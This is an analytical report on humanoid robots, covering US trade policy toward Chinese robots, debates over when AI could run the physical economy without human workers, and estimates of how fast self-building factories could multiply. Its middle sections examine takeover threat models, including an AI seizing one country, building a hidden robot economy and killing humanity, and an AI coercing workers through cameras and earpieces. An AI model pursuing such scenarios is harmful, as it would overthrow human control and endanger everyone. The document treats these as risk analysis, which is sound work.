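China's government has made humanoids a national priority. Vermeer and colleagues cite a US commission's account of a Chinese plan to build a world-class "innovative ecosystem" for humanoids by 2025, with support from government funds. Chinese companies now ship nearly all the world's humanoids. Of the 23 robotics startups on Business Today's list, 15 are Chinese and six are from the United States. The list may count one Chinese company twice, since "Xvariable Robot" looks like a translation of the Chinese name of X Square Robot, another company on the list. If so, the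 Chinese share would be 14 of 22.

The American government has responded with trade policy. In September 2025, it opened an investigation into imports of robots and industrial machinery. On July 28, 2026, the communications regulator, the FCC (2026), added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to a list of equipment that it considers an unacceptable risk to national security. The category covers mobile robots such as humanoids and four-legged machines. Companies can no longer get the approval they need to sell new foreign-made models in the United States, but they can keep selling models that the FCC had already approved.

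The FCC's two reasons were that depending on foreign robots could let a supplier disrupt the economy, and that hostile actors could use the robots to spy on Americans or take control of the machines remotely. Vermeer and colleagues had raised a similar worry about hijacking the year before.

Reuters' *Trump administration bans Chinese humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the government also wanted to protect the construction of AI data centres and bring manufacturing back to the United States. On the same day, the FCC restricted foreign power inverters, which connect batteries and solar panels to the grid and to data-centre equipment. Officials wanted to avoid another dependence like the one on rare earths, minerals whose supply China has used to win concessions. This suggests that the AI race is intensifying the rivalry over robots at least as much as the reverse.

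The rule applies to every robot made abroad, whoever owns the factory, although the headline mentions only Chinese robots. The Department of War has been exempting some of them since September. According to Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026), the department considers security risks, supply chains and whether the applicant is committed to building up manufacturing in the United States.

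On October 28, President Trump declared that imports of robotics and industrial machinery threaten national security. The Straits Times' *Trump says imported robotics pose national security risks* (2026) reports that he imposed no tariffs and instead ordered talks with other governments and a progress report within 180 days. American manufacturers rely on imports for most types of robots, so tariffs would have raised their costs immediately. The Legal 500's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics And Industrial Machinery* (2026) says the proclamation also raises the possibility of a programme to encourage investment in American production.

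These policies mainly concern where companies build robots, not how safely the robots' AI behaves. They make it harder for China to hijack robots in American homes and factories, but an American-made robot can have security flaws too. They could also mean fewer new robots in the United States for a few years, then more once new factories open.

The American and Chinese robotics industries remain closely connected. Unitree, which the Pentagon recently added to its list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, has partnered with Nvidia to use one of Nvidia's most advanced chips to control a robot. Nvidia therefore profits when either country's robot makers do well. Nvidia says that data from the robots will stay in the United States and that Unitree's biggest customers are American universities and research institutes.

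### Why RAND wants both caution and more American robots

Vermeer and colleagues warn that robots could become a danger to the whole country, but also suggest that the United States consider defending its own robot industry. They mention securing supply chains, building up domestic production, taking a larger part in setting international standards and watching Chinese investment in American robot firms. These positions are compatible if the main danger is Chinese control of robots, because an American company is less likely than a Chinese one to send its robots a hostile update on Beijing's orders.

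They are harder to reconcile if the main danger is a misaligned AI, which could hijack American robots as easily as Chinese ones. In that case, a larger American industry gives the AI more machines to use. China's leaders could apply the same reasoning to the United States, and each government's precautions would then give the other a reason to build faster.

Vermeer and colleagues also say that few, if any, general restrictions could be placed on robots' abilities without harming American competitiveness. This is some of the best available evidence for the last step of the racing argument, because it gives an official who fears losing to China a reason to reject almost any such restriction. But it concerns care with robots, and does not show that competition over robots makes governments less careful with frontier models.

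### Losing the race to general AI but winning the next one

In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill suggest another reason for states to compete over robots. They discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win an industrial explosion, which is rapid growth in physical production once automated factories can build more automated factories. They think authoritarian states might have a structural advantage. One plausible reason is that such a government can seize land, override local objections and order banks to lend, while a democracy may spend years arguing over permits.

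Davidson and MacAskill also suggest that a country whose economy was twice the size of its rival's might gain the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology, enough to dominate it militarily. Size alone gives no such lead today. India's economy is several times the size of Israel's, but India is not decades ahead in technology. The claim assumes that AI-driven growth would also bring better technology, which nobody has yet been able to observe.

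If governments came to believe this, racing could either intensify or ease. Winning the race to AGI would no longer be enough to make the leading state feel safe. It would also want factories, mines and a supply of robots ready to expand, and it might resist any delay in building them. But a state that was behind in AI would have a second way to catch up, so it might be less desperate and have less reason to rush an unsafe model into use.

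### Whether robotics diverts resources from frontier models

Robotics might also slow general AI by taking people, money and chips that would otherwise go into frontier models.

The evidence is mixed on whether robotics diverts people from frontier AI. Activant Capital reports that Generalist's founders came from the Google DeepMind teams behind PaLM-E and RT-2. Both were models for robots, so the founders' departure probably took little from work on language models. Diversion is clearer at OpenAI, where, according to Huxiu, the robotics team was led by Aditya Ramesh, a central figure behind the image generator DALL·E and the video generator Sora. He could presumably have worked on other general models instead. But many of the people robot companies hire, such as gear designers and the operators who record training data, would never have worked on frontier AI.

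For some investments, it is easier to guess where the money would otherwise have gone. In May 2026, Situational Awareness, the investment firm of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, co-led a funding round of about $1 billion for Physical Intelligence. Given Aschenbrenner's background, the firm could easily have put the money into general AI instead. Samsung would more likely have spent its 19 trillion won on other electronics.

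Chips are the scarcest resource, and robotics companies probably divert few of them from frontier developers. Suppose robotics companies spend a third of their new investment on chips. That share is a guess, and probably a high one, because these companies also have to build machines. At McKinsey's pace of investment, they would spend about $10.5 billion a year on chips, or 2.4% of Nvidia's data-centre sales. If chip factories could not increase their output and all these chips would otherwise have gone to frontier developers, those developers would have 2.4% fewer. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, developers would make up a 2.4% shortfall in five or six days. If growth were only 2.5-fold a year, it would take about ten days.

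Over several years, the effect could reverse. Steady orders from robot companies would encourage chipmakers to build more factories, and frontier developers could use some of the extra capacity. Either way, robotics currently uses too few chips to change the date of general AI by much.

A sudden fall in robotics funding could also free up resources for general AI. Minfin's columnist notes that the best model in RoboWild, a test of 341 simulated tasks, completed only 13.28% of them. The columnist does not rule out that in 2027 some investors will start to prefer companies that automate a single factory job, already have several customers, and can install their system on another production line without long retraining. If makers of general-purpose robots lost their funding, they would have to lay off many researchers, the best of whom would probably find work at frontier AI companies.

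## When AI systems could do without human workers

Robotics affects how long a dangerous AI would need people, whether or not it changes when such an AI arrives. AI runs in data centres that depend on people to repair power lines, mine quartz for silicon and fix the machines in chip factories. An AI that killed all of these workers today would soon lose its electricity and shut down. An AI that aimed to keep running would therefore have a reason to keep them alive. Robots that could do all of their work would remove that reason.

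Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk at the evaluation organization METR, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI that could do without human workers. In January 2026 she defined it as a population of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots behind them, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Such a population would have to make new chips, because existing ones eventually wear out. It would also need enough robots already in place. If people had still been doing the physical work at power stations when they died, the grid might fail before the AI could build robots to replace them, even if the AI knew how to run the stations. The date when AI becomes self-sufficient therefore depends on how many machines companies have put to work as well as on how capable the AI is.

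### Why killing everyone would take robots

Turchin argues in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that an AI could destroy humanity and itself without robots, but would need machines that work independently of people to rule an empty world. In the best-known scenario, those machines are nanotechnology, microscopic robots that copy themselves and build things atom by atom. A hostile AI could develop them secretly within weeks and then kill everyone at once. Ordinary robots have none of these advantages. People would see the factories going up and could bomb them, along with the AI's data centres and power supply.

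Many people doubt that nanotechnology or superintelligence is possible, so Turchin also describes a route that needs neither. First, the AI gains control of one country, perhaps by advising a puppet who wins an election. It then builds robots there, which build more robots, until its hidden economy is about as large as the world's. Finally, it attacks everyone else with diseases, nuclear weapons and drones. The robots would probably include humanoids, but these would be used to operate machinery designed for people, not to fight.

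The second stage is the hardest to believe. Turchin guesses that it might take about a year and admits that hiding it could be difficult. An economy that large would need mines and power stations, which would be easy to spot in satellite images. But Turchin mentions that an AI could skip this stage if every household already owned a robot, because companies would have built the machines openly before the AI needed them.

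### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years, and wrote in January that it might happen within five. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and robots, thinks there is less than a 10% chance of it happening within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen.

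Lee's caution comes partly from a forecast he got wrong. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to watch Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but most places still don't have its robots. Lee can't say exactly why, though he suspects thin profits and the cost of making the robots reliable and maintaining them. He expects humanoids to spread slowly too. Even after somebody builds a prototype that can do everything a human worker can, he thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

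Cotra expects companies to automate physical work and software at the same time, while AI becomes much more intelligent. A later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, divides the path into stages. AI reaches "adequacy" in a field when it could make at least some progress without any humans. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would slow the field more than removing the humans would, and "supremacy" when removing the humans would speed the field up. Farm machinery has not reached even adequacy, because a combine harvester does nothing without farmers.

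Cotra expects AI to reach adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity about two years later, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI could probably learn physical skills from far less data than today's models need. After that, she thinks, running everything from the mines to the data centres would mainly require installing AI in enough places and making enough machines for it to operate. On this account, the timing depends on progress in AI research, and robots come last, whereas Lee thinks robots will be slow to arrive.

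### Brains or bodies

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots are not very useful. Cotra suspects that their software limits them more than their hardware does, as happened with self-driving cars. Lee thinks that the hardware is also far from good enough.

Teleoperation offers a rough test of whether a robot's body or its software is holding it back. If the robot does a job well when a person steers it but badly on its own, the software is the problem. *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026), an article in Lee's own newsletter, Understanding AI, gives an example that supports Cotra's view. Tesla's Optimus robots could serve drinks at an event in October 2024, but apparently only under remote control.

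Pouring drinks takes little dexterity, though. The roboticist Benjie Holson estimates from videos that robots trained by teleoperation are precise to within about one to three centimetres. Their operators also feel almost nothing through the robot's hands. That is enough for folding towels but not for fitting small parts together. The robots' AI seems to be the main limit on rough work, but fine work also requires better hardware.

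If Cotra is right, robots could improve quickly. Infobae's *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026), a Spanish version of an *Economist* editorial, reports that, by one measure, language models' ability to control robots doubles every two months. That rate is a poor guide to when robots will be reliable enough for factories, because a score that starts very low can double several times and still be low.

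### Hands and touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several kinds of factory robot, thinks humanoid makers are training their robots on the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he points out that AI learned speech, images and text from recordings that already preserved what people need to understand them. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. Brooks therefore expects companies that train robots on videos of people's hands to fail, however many videos they collect.

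A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In an experiment Brooks describes from Roland Johansson's laboratory, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. When the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. Brooks concluded in September 2025 that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Six months earlier, Nvidia's Jensen Huang had called useful humanoids a "few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American. Both men have a commercial interest, since Huang sells chips to humanoid makers and Brooks's current company makes wheeled warehouse robots.

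The match experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The woman still lit the match after suddenly losing a sense she had relied on all her life. A robot that took 28 seconds to light a match could still do many useful jobs, especially if there were no people left to do them faster. One of Brooks's readers objected that language models had learned to use words without seeing the things they refer to, which many sceptics had thought impossible. Another suggested that infrared, ultrasound and other sensors could make up for a poor sense of touch. Brooks replied that he wasn't arguing against such solutions, only against relying on ordinary cameras. That is a much narrower claim, and if it is right, companies could still succeed sooner by adding better sensors.

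Robot hands improved in 2026. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* says that the best now match or surpass the dexterity of human hands, though not their sensitivity. No robot can find a single grain of sand by touch, as people can. Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* adds that some companies have packed thousands of sensors into one fingertip, but these sensors don't survive heavy use. Prices are falling as well. 곽's *휴머노이드, 춤 추는 시대 끝났다…‘몸체 100배 난도’ 글로벌 손의 전쟁* (2026) reports that Unitree's new hand weighs half as much as last year's model and costs 39,900 yuan, or less than $6,000. European hands can cost more than €100,000.

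Robot hands are still difficult to mass-produce. Tangermann (2026), in *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot*, reports that Tesla was building several hundred Optimus robots a week by August but kept most of them for testing and collecting data. KultureGeek's *Tesla produit des centaines de robots Optimus par semaine* explains that workers still have to fit more than 100 small parts into the hands and forearms, partly because automated equipment can't align some of them precisely enough. The touch sensors are so unreliable that Tesla has designed a replaceable glove to hold them. A self-sufficient AI would need robots that can build other robots, including their hands, without human workers. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, told *The Economist* that a robot would be able to assemble others like itself in less than two years. If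 one does so by the end of 2028, without people finishing the difficult parts, Cotra's forecast will look much more likely.

### Breakdowns and repairs

Lee worries even more about durability than about hands. With food and rest, a human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Companies' published success rates also vary widely. Most of the results below come from Rivière and Denain's review, and the Xiaomi result comes from Live in the Future.

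| Robot | Job | Success rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized warehouse robots | Picking and moving varied goods | Over 99% | Close to human or faster |
| Humanoids at the battery maker CATL | Plugging connectors into battery packs | 99%, according to the company | Human |
| Figure humanoid | Sorting packages for an hour | About 95% | About a quarter of human speed |
| Xiaomi humanoid | Fitting nuts on a car assembly line for three hours | 90.2% | Kept up with the line |
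| Physical Intelligence robots | Difficult tasks, such as turning a key | About 52% | A fifth of human speed with the key |

Xiaomi's robot had 76 seconds for each car, so it failed about once every 13 minutes. In a factory without people, another robot would have to notice and correct each failure. CATL's result is more impressive because its connectors hang from flexible cables, which are hard for robots to handle, but it covers one job in one factory. Rivière and Denain found that robots have rarely been shown to transfer a skill to new objects and places.

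A robot fleet can keep running despite frequent breakdowns if repairs are quick. Suppose that each robot breaks down after 120 hours of work, and that other robots need 12 hours to make and fit the spare parts. The fleet would then spend 10% of its working time on repairs, leaving 90% for other tasks. If each repair took 120 hours, repairs would take up all of the fleet's working time.

Lee says that a robot that had to return to the factory every week would not be economically viable. That is true while it competes with human workers, because few companies would buy it. An AI with no human workers left could still use such robots if it could repair them. But it would need a large fleet to begin with, and companies won't build one until the robots pay for themselves. Poor durability could therefore delay self-sufficiency by keeping robots scarce, even if it would not stop an AI that already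 had plenty of them.

### The last few jobs

Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job with specialized machines and hire a person for the rest. Specialized machines are often cheaper and faster. In parcel sorting, The Robot Report puts the best humanoid demonstrations at about 1,000 items an hour and specialized robots at 1,300 to nearly 3,000. Even Amazon's warehouse robot Vulcan, one of the most reliable in Rivière and Denain's review, calls for a person when it can't handle an item.

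The remaining jobs are scattered over the world. Somebody has to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables, and if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile. So the number of people an AI needs depends on both how much of the work is automated and how many places it relies on. If 100,000 mines, factories and power stations each needed one person on each of three daily shifts, the AI would need 300,000 people even if robots did nearly everything.

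Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will eventually take over these leftover jobs, much as language models learned programming, conversation and essay writing at about the same time. She finds it plausible that millions of robots could sustain a large AI population with the help of only thousands of people. Lee thinks it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions. But the present economy also serves eight billion humans, and an AI with no use for them could abandon most farms, shops and houses, and choose simpler ways to make chips. Nobody has yet counted the jobs that would remain, and Cotra would like someone to map them and track their number over time. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people.

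Some of those people know things that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings each machine needs and what goes wrong without those settings.

Cotra replies that chipmakers have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge before anybody vanishes, because AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make. She adds that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that automation would help chip factories as much as she expects, since they have probably automated most of the routine work already. The remaining workers fix unusual faults, which are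 the hardest to collect training data on. His thought experiment is still a little unfair to Cotra, because an AI that planned to do without these workers could wait until it had learned from them.

### Ruling people instead of replacing them

Needing human workers gives an AI a reason to keep them alive, but not to leave them in charge. Slave owners held power for centuries over people whose labor they depended on. Turchin accepts that an AI without robots could rule the world by enslaving people. Cotra thinks an AI might take over and keep firm control while people still did essential physical work.

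Workers who can't be replaced have power only if they can collectively refuse to work. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. These people would need no special training, because the AI would supply the knowledge. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can, though he hopes nobody would accept it. The cameras would also help the AI spot anyone organizing a strike.

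An AI would find it very difficult to watch and coerce tens of millions of workers in many countries, and a small fraction of them could do serious damage through sabotage. A few thousand would be much easier to control, and Cotra points out that an AI might find that many people willing to side with it. Robots could therefore weaken the check that human workers provide long before they removed it, because each cut in the number of essential workers would leave fewer people an AI would need to win over or threaten.

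### Surviving on scrap

An AI might also attack before robots had spread through the economy. In one online exchange, a writer who expects a fast takeover argued that a superintelligence could get people to release new diseases within weeks, and could rebuild the power grid if it then failed. A sceptic replied that the AI's robots and chips would depend on modern industry to keep working. In the sceptic's view, the grid would collapse within days without human workers, so the AI would have destroyed its own supply of electricity and spare parts.

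The first writer then proposed a more specific scenario in which every human dies at once, leaving a single AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI runs on one chip powered by a solar panel and controls two robots. The robots search nearby houses for more chips and panels, which can last for decades, and use each new set to run another copy of the AI. If one robot breaks, the other repairs it. Simple robots without fingers, which students have built for $20,000, can already cook a meal under remote control. The AI has no deadline, so it could eventually make new chips by methods too slow to be profitable for a company.

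The sceptic conceded that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild industry this way, though painfully and slowly. But the sceptic expected the first dangerous AI to need far more computing power than this, and thought it would probably have to work through human industry for months or years. People could use that time to detect it or to make safer AI.

The scrap scenario relies on some generous assumptions. Today's frontier models run on servers full of chips, not a single chip, and even a terrible pandemic would probably leave survivors who could smash solar panels. The robots would also have to take chips out of old computers and wire them up again. Rivière and Denain judged that robots were still a long way from connecting cables inside a computer case and found that none had attempted the whole job. But if the scenario did work, two good robots would be enough to start with. Millions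 of commercial robots would speed up the recovery, but the AI could survive without them.

### Machines that are not robots

Cotra thinks a superintelligence might bypass ordinary robots. It could direct people and laboratory equipment in experiments to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Bacteria show that something like this can exist, since they reproduce within hours using common materials. But an AI would need organisms that could also produce electricity and computing power. An engineered virus could kill people but would provide neither, so being able to make one would not make an AI self-sufficient.

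Lee accepts that enough clever AI systems would probably find a way to do without human workers eventually, but he thinks it could take decades. He compares the problem to flight. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, yet nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. Cotra finds it hard to rule out a much faster breakthrough.

### What each view means for robot makers

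If Cotra is right, AI will soon be clever enough to run the physical economy and will mainly lack machines. The robots that companies sell over the next ten years would then affect when AI could survive without people. Robots in chip factories, mines and power stations would matter most. *The Economist* expects humanoids to arrive in homes first, and reports that experts think the first million could be in American kitchens and laundry rooms within 5 to 15 years. Household robots would not help keep data centres running unless they were versatile enough for an AI to send them to work elsewhere.

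If Lee is right, people will remain indispensable for decades, and today's humanoids add almost nothing to the risk that an AI could kill everyone and keep running without human workers. Specialized robots would also add little, as long as each still needed a person nearby. Lee says he would change his mind if the number of humanoids rose sharply, even if their hands were crude, because people could redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs. Shipments are already rising quickly, but more than 60% of those in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research, according to Counterpoint figures in Hindustan Times. A surge in robots that replaced workers would be a much clearer warning. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has predicted that two-legged robots will do useful work alongside human tradespeople by April 2028, according to UnHerd's *Why people hate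 humanoid robots* (2026). Even that would fit Lee's view, because the tradespeople would still be working there.

Holding back robots would not prevent a takeover by an AI that could rule through human workers, but it might give the AI a reason to keep people alive afterwards. If tiny biological machines could replace human workers before humanoid robots could, humanoids would have little effect on when AI systems could do without people. Automated laboratories would matter more, because they could run the experiments needed to invent such machines.

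## How fast robots could multiply

Lee expects capable robots to take 10 to 20 years to spread after somebody builds a good enough prototype. Robots could multiply much faster if they also built the factories that make robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), a self-described rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates that the number of robots could then double in about a year.

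The speed matters partly because many routes to an AI takeover depend on new machines, as Davidson and Hadshar point out. It also affects how much today's robot industry matters, because a large stock of commercial robots gives a hostile AI less of an advantage if the AI could soon build its own.

### From directed workers to very small machines

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to increase physical production before robots can replace people. An AI would watch and instruct workers through their phones, much as in the society Cotra and Lee discuss. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would double the output of the average worker, that better management would triple the output of the average firm, and that office workers moving into manual jobs would double the workforce. Together, these changes would increase production 12-fold, which they round down to about 10-fold.

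This stage needs phones rather than robots, but a tenfold gain looks too high. The factors overlap, since part of running a firm well is getting more out of its workers. Labor also doesn't always limit production. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* noted that metal and chemical plants typically run day and night already, so better instructions would add little there.

In the next stage, machines do all the physical work, including making more machines. One factory makes parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so the whole network can reproduce without any single robot having to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar expect many of the early machines to be humanoids, because most existing equipment is designed for people. More specialized machines would gradually replace them.

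The last stage is nanotechnology. Small organisms usually reproduce faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. From these examples, Davidson and Hadshar conclude that machines might eventually double in days or weeks. One reader objected that most living things eat compounds that other organisms have already made, while machines need materials smelted from rock, which takes roughly 100 times as much energy per kilogram. Someone replied that duckweed makes its own food from sunlight and still doubles in days. But an industrial economy has to produce steel, chips and electricity, while duckweed only has to copy itself.

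Davidson and Hadshar expect this industrial growth to start later than the rapid growth of AI's cognitive abilities, because physical tasks are more varied and companies have fewer recordings of people doing them. They also expect it to be slower, partly because a company can run millions of copies of a trained AI at once but would need years to build millions of humanoid robots, even after perfecting the design. They estimate that robot technology also improves more slowly, doubling in efficiency every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms and about two years for AI chips. A reader pointed out that data since 2008 suggest chip efficiency doubles every four to five years, and one of the two agreed. This weakens the comparison with chips, but not the comparison with algorithms or the argument that AI can be copied faster than robots can be built.

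### Two estimates of about a year

The number of robots in the world last took six years to double. Human workers and customers limited that growth, so it says little about factories that run themselves. Davidson and Hadshar instead start by comparing what factories own with what they produce:

doubling time ≈ value of buildings and machines ÷ value added per year

Value added is a factory's sales minus what it pays other firms for materials and parts. A $1 billion factory that adds $0.5 billion a year needs two years to produce its own value. (The summary table in the post has this fraction upside down, but the worked example is right.)

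The post gives $2.6 billion of value added and $5.4 billion of physical capital for all American manufacturing in 2022, but both figures must be in trillions. The table *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry*, in the Economic Report of the President (2025), lists $2.6845 trillion of value added, and Thomas's *U.S. Production* gives $2.9 trillion for 2025. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023* shows that the construction industry alone had $458 billion of fixed assets in 2022, so manufacturing cannot have had only $5.4 billion. The mistake does not affect the result, because the ratio of capital to value added is about 2.1 years (5.4 ÷ 2.6) in either unit.

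Davidson and Hadshar then correct their estimate. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens the doubling time a little. The ratio also leaves out labour, which is very roughly half the cost of making machines, but they expect robots to cost less than people and to offset this expense by working at night. Their largest correction is for better management by AI, which they think might make doubling two to four times as fast. That brings the estimate down to a year or less.

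The formula also ignores compound growth. If new machines start producing immediately, the doubling time is the ratio multiplied by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), or about 1.4 years. If factories also had to replace 10% of their machines each year because of wear, doubling would take about 1.8 years. The estimate of one year therefore depends mostly on how much AI would improve factory operations, which nobody has measured.

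Their other estimate asks how long a humanoid would take to pay for itself:

doubling time ≈ cost of a robot ÷ value of its work per year

An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar multiply this by three because a robot can work day and night, and by two because a capable AI would make it more productive than the average person. The robot's work is then worth $240,000 a year. A robot that cost $100,000 would pay for itself in five months.

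Davidson and Hadshar consider a doubling time of five months too fast. Manufacturers now set a robot's price by spreading the cost of the factory over many years. If robots doubled every year, new factories would have to pay for themselves in about one year instead of ten, so they would add ten times as much to the price of each robot. A five-month doubling would also require building factories in weeks rather than the usual one or two years. They think these problems would mostly disappear at a doubling time of about two years, so they raise their estimate to one to two years. They then lower it to a year or less because AI could replace the engineers and managers whose pay might make up half the cost of a robot.

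The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Both give about two years before Davidson and Hadshar allow for cheap AI labour, and that allowance is a guess in both cases. Both methods also assume that people reinvest everything the machines make. In the discussion below Davidson and Hadshar's post, one of them acknowledged that people now consume about 80% of output and reinvest 20%, and that doublings would take five times as long if this continued. For the real world, rather than their hypothetical case, they conclude that early doublings would take on the order of a few years.

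### Growth industry by industry

Binder tests the idea with much more detailed data. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The latest detailed set describes 402 industries in 2017. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry uses. Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed the method, used it in 1945 to forecast how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

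The calculation is easiest to follow for an economy with only one industry. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of materials and energy, takes another 10 cents to replace worn-out equipment, and requires 80 cents' worth of equipment. (These figures are invented.) If nobody consumes anything, 50 cents of each dollar is left for new equipment:

growth rate = (1 − 0.40 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 0.625 per year

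doubling time = 0.69 ÷ 0.625 ≈ 1.1 years

Binder solves the same problem for hundreds of industries at once, to find the fastest rate at which they could all grow together. John von Neumann worked out how to do this. In an economy growing at that rate, machinery would make up 17% of output instead of today's 1%, and construction almost 20% instead of 5%.

Binder finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its output about once a year, or every 20 months if it reinvested half. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder's technical series on the subject, shows how each added cost slows growth. These are its growth rates, converted into doubling times in years:

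| Costs included | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night, with normal stops | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Also more expensive mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Also construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Also consumption by people | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The last row uses a standard economic model of how much people save. Binder expects the true values to fall between the two right-hand columns, because robots could work at night but machines would still need time to cool down and be repaired. Calculations for other rich countries give similar results.

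Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and does $260,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar's figure is five months, mainly because their robot costs more than three times as much. But the whole economy still takes about a year to double, because robots are only a small part of what has to be built. In the fastest-growing economy, making robots takes up 1.4% of output, and most of the rest goes into things like buildings, machine tools, metals and power stations.

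In the technical series, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computers lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years if plants run as they do now. This doesn't support the claim in Binder's article that such an increase would not affect growth significantly. Growth would still be extremely fast by today's standards, but cheap robots and efficient AI clearly matter.

Robots could also multiply faster than these estimates suggest. Modern factories use expensive machines to save on human labour, which would make less sense if robot labour were cheap. A 1947 steel mill employed more people per ton of steel than a modern one but needed less machinery, so robots could copy it faster. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets industries adopt older methods, remove offices and other things only human workers need, and build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner.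 The doubling time falls to between four and eight months, though Binder admits that several of these savings are very uncertain.

### The first few years would be slower

An economy could grow this fast only after reorganizing to make machines. The American economy now mostly produces consumer goods and services. Binder models this shift in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, holding living standards constant and using electricity output as the best single measure of the economy's size.

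Electricity output takes 4.3 years to double if plants run as they do now, and 2.4 years if they run day and night. Construction delays and a realistic level of saving raise the second figure to four or five years. The next doubling takes only about two more years. Converting existing buildings and machines would save a few months at most, because people still need most of them and some, such as houses, are of little use for making steel.

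Robot production starts from almost nothing and grows much faster than electricity. The number of robots passes 20 million after about four years and reaches hundreds of millions after eight. Binder checks this against Epoch AI's study of robot parts suppliers. Epoch AI found that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand suddenly surged. Even the lower figure is about 60 times the highest forecast for 2026.

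### Energy, mines and chips

One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's post argued that solar power sets a hard limit on growth. A solar panel takes one to four years, depending on its type, to generate the energy used to make it. Binder agrees that this "energy payback time" limits growth. If the energy from each panel goes straight into making more, the number of panels could double in about eight months with a one-year payback time, but only every 2.8 years with a four-year one. Yearly doubling would therefore be possible with the best panels but not with the slowest.

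In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder argues that engineers could design solar panels that can be reproduced much faster. Today's panels contain a lot of material to help them last 25 years, which is wasteful if the number of panels doubles every few months. In about ten days, a system of panels, cables and storage designed to last one year could generate as much energy as was used to make it. Including factories and delivery times, Binder estimates that such a system could double in two to three weeks.

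That design depends on engineering progress that could take decades, including solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale. It is good evidence against the claim that physics forbids rapid growth, but weak evidence about the first few years. Binder estimates that, with technology expected by 2030, an all-electric economy would double in about 1.4 years on nuclear power or 1.5 on solar. The solar figure includes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder accepts is not enough.

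Mines are slow to build as well. Another reader cited typical times of more than a decade to explore a deposit and show that it is worth mining, 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction. The reply was that the economy could still double every year even if mines took three years to build. Planners would have to start seven new mines for every existing one, so that there were eight times as many three years later. That would take a larger share of the robots' work, but mining is only about 1% of the economy.

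This works only if planners already know where the ore is. Binder estimates that doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would take about 800 million tonnes of copper. Known reserves of 980 million tonnes are enough for one doubling, but the next would need poorer deposits or more aluminium, which can replace copper in most electrical equipment. Oil is a harder problem, because an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves.

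Binder also accounts for the time buildings spend under construction, when they produce nothing. If each building took an average of two years to become useful after its materials arrived, the shortest doubling time would rise from about 10 months to 17. Builders can sometimes work much faster, as they did on Tesla's Shanghai factory, which took 168 days.

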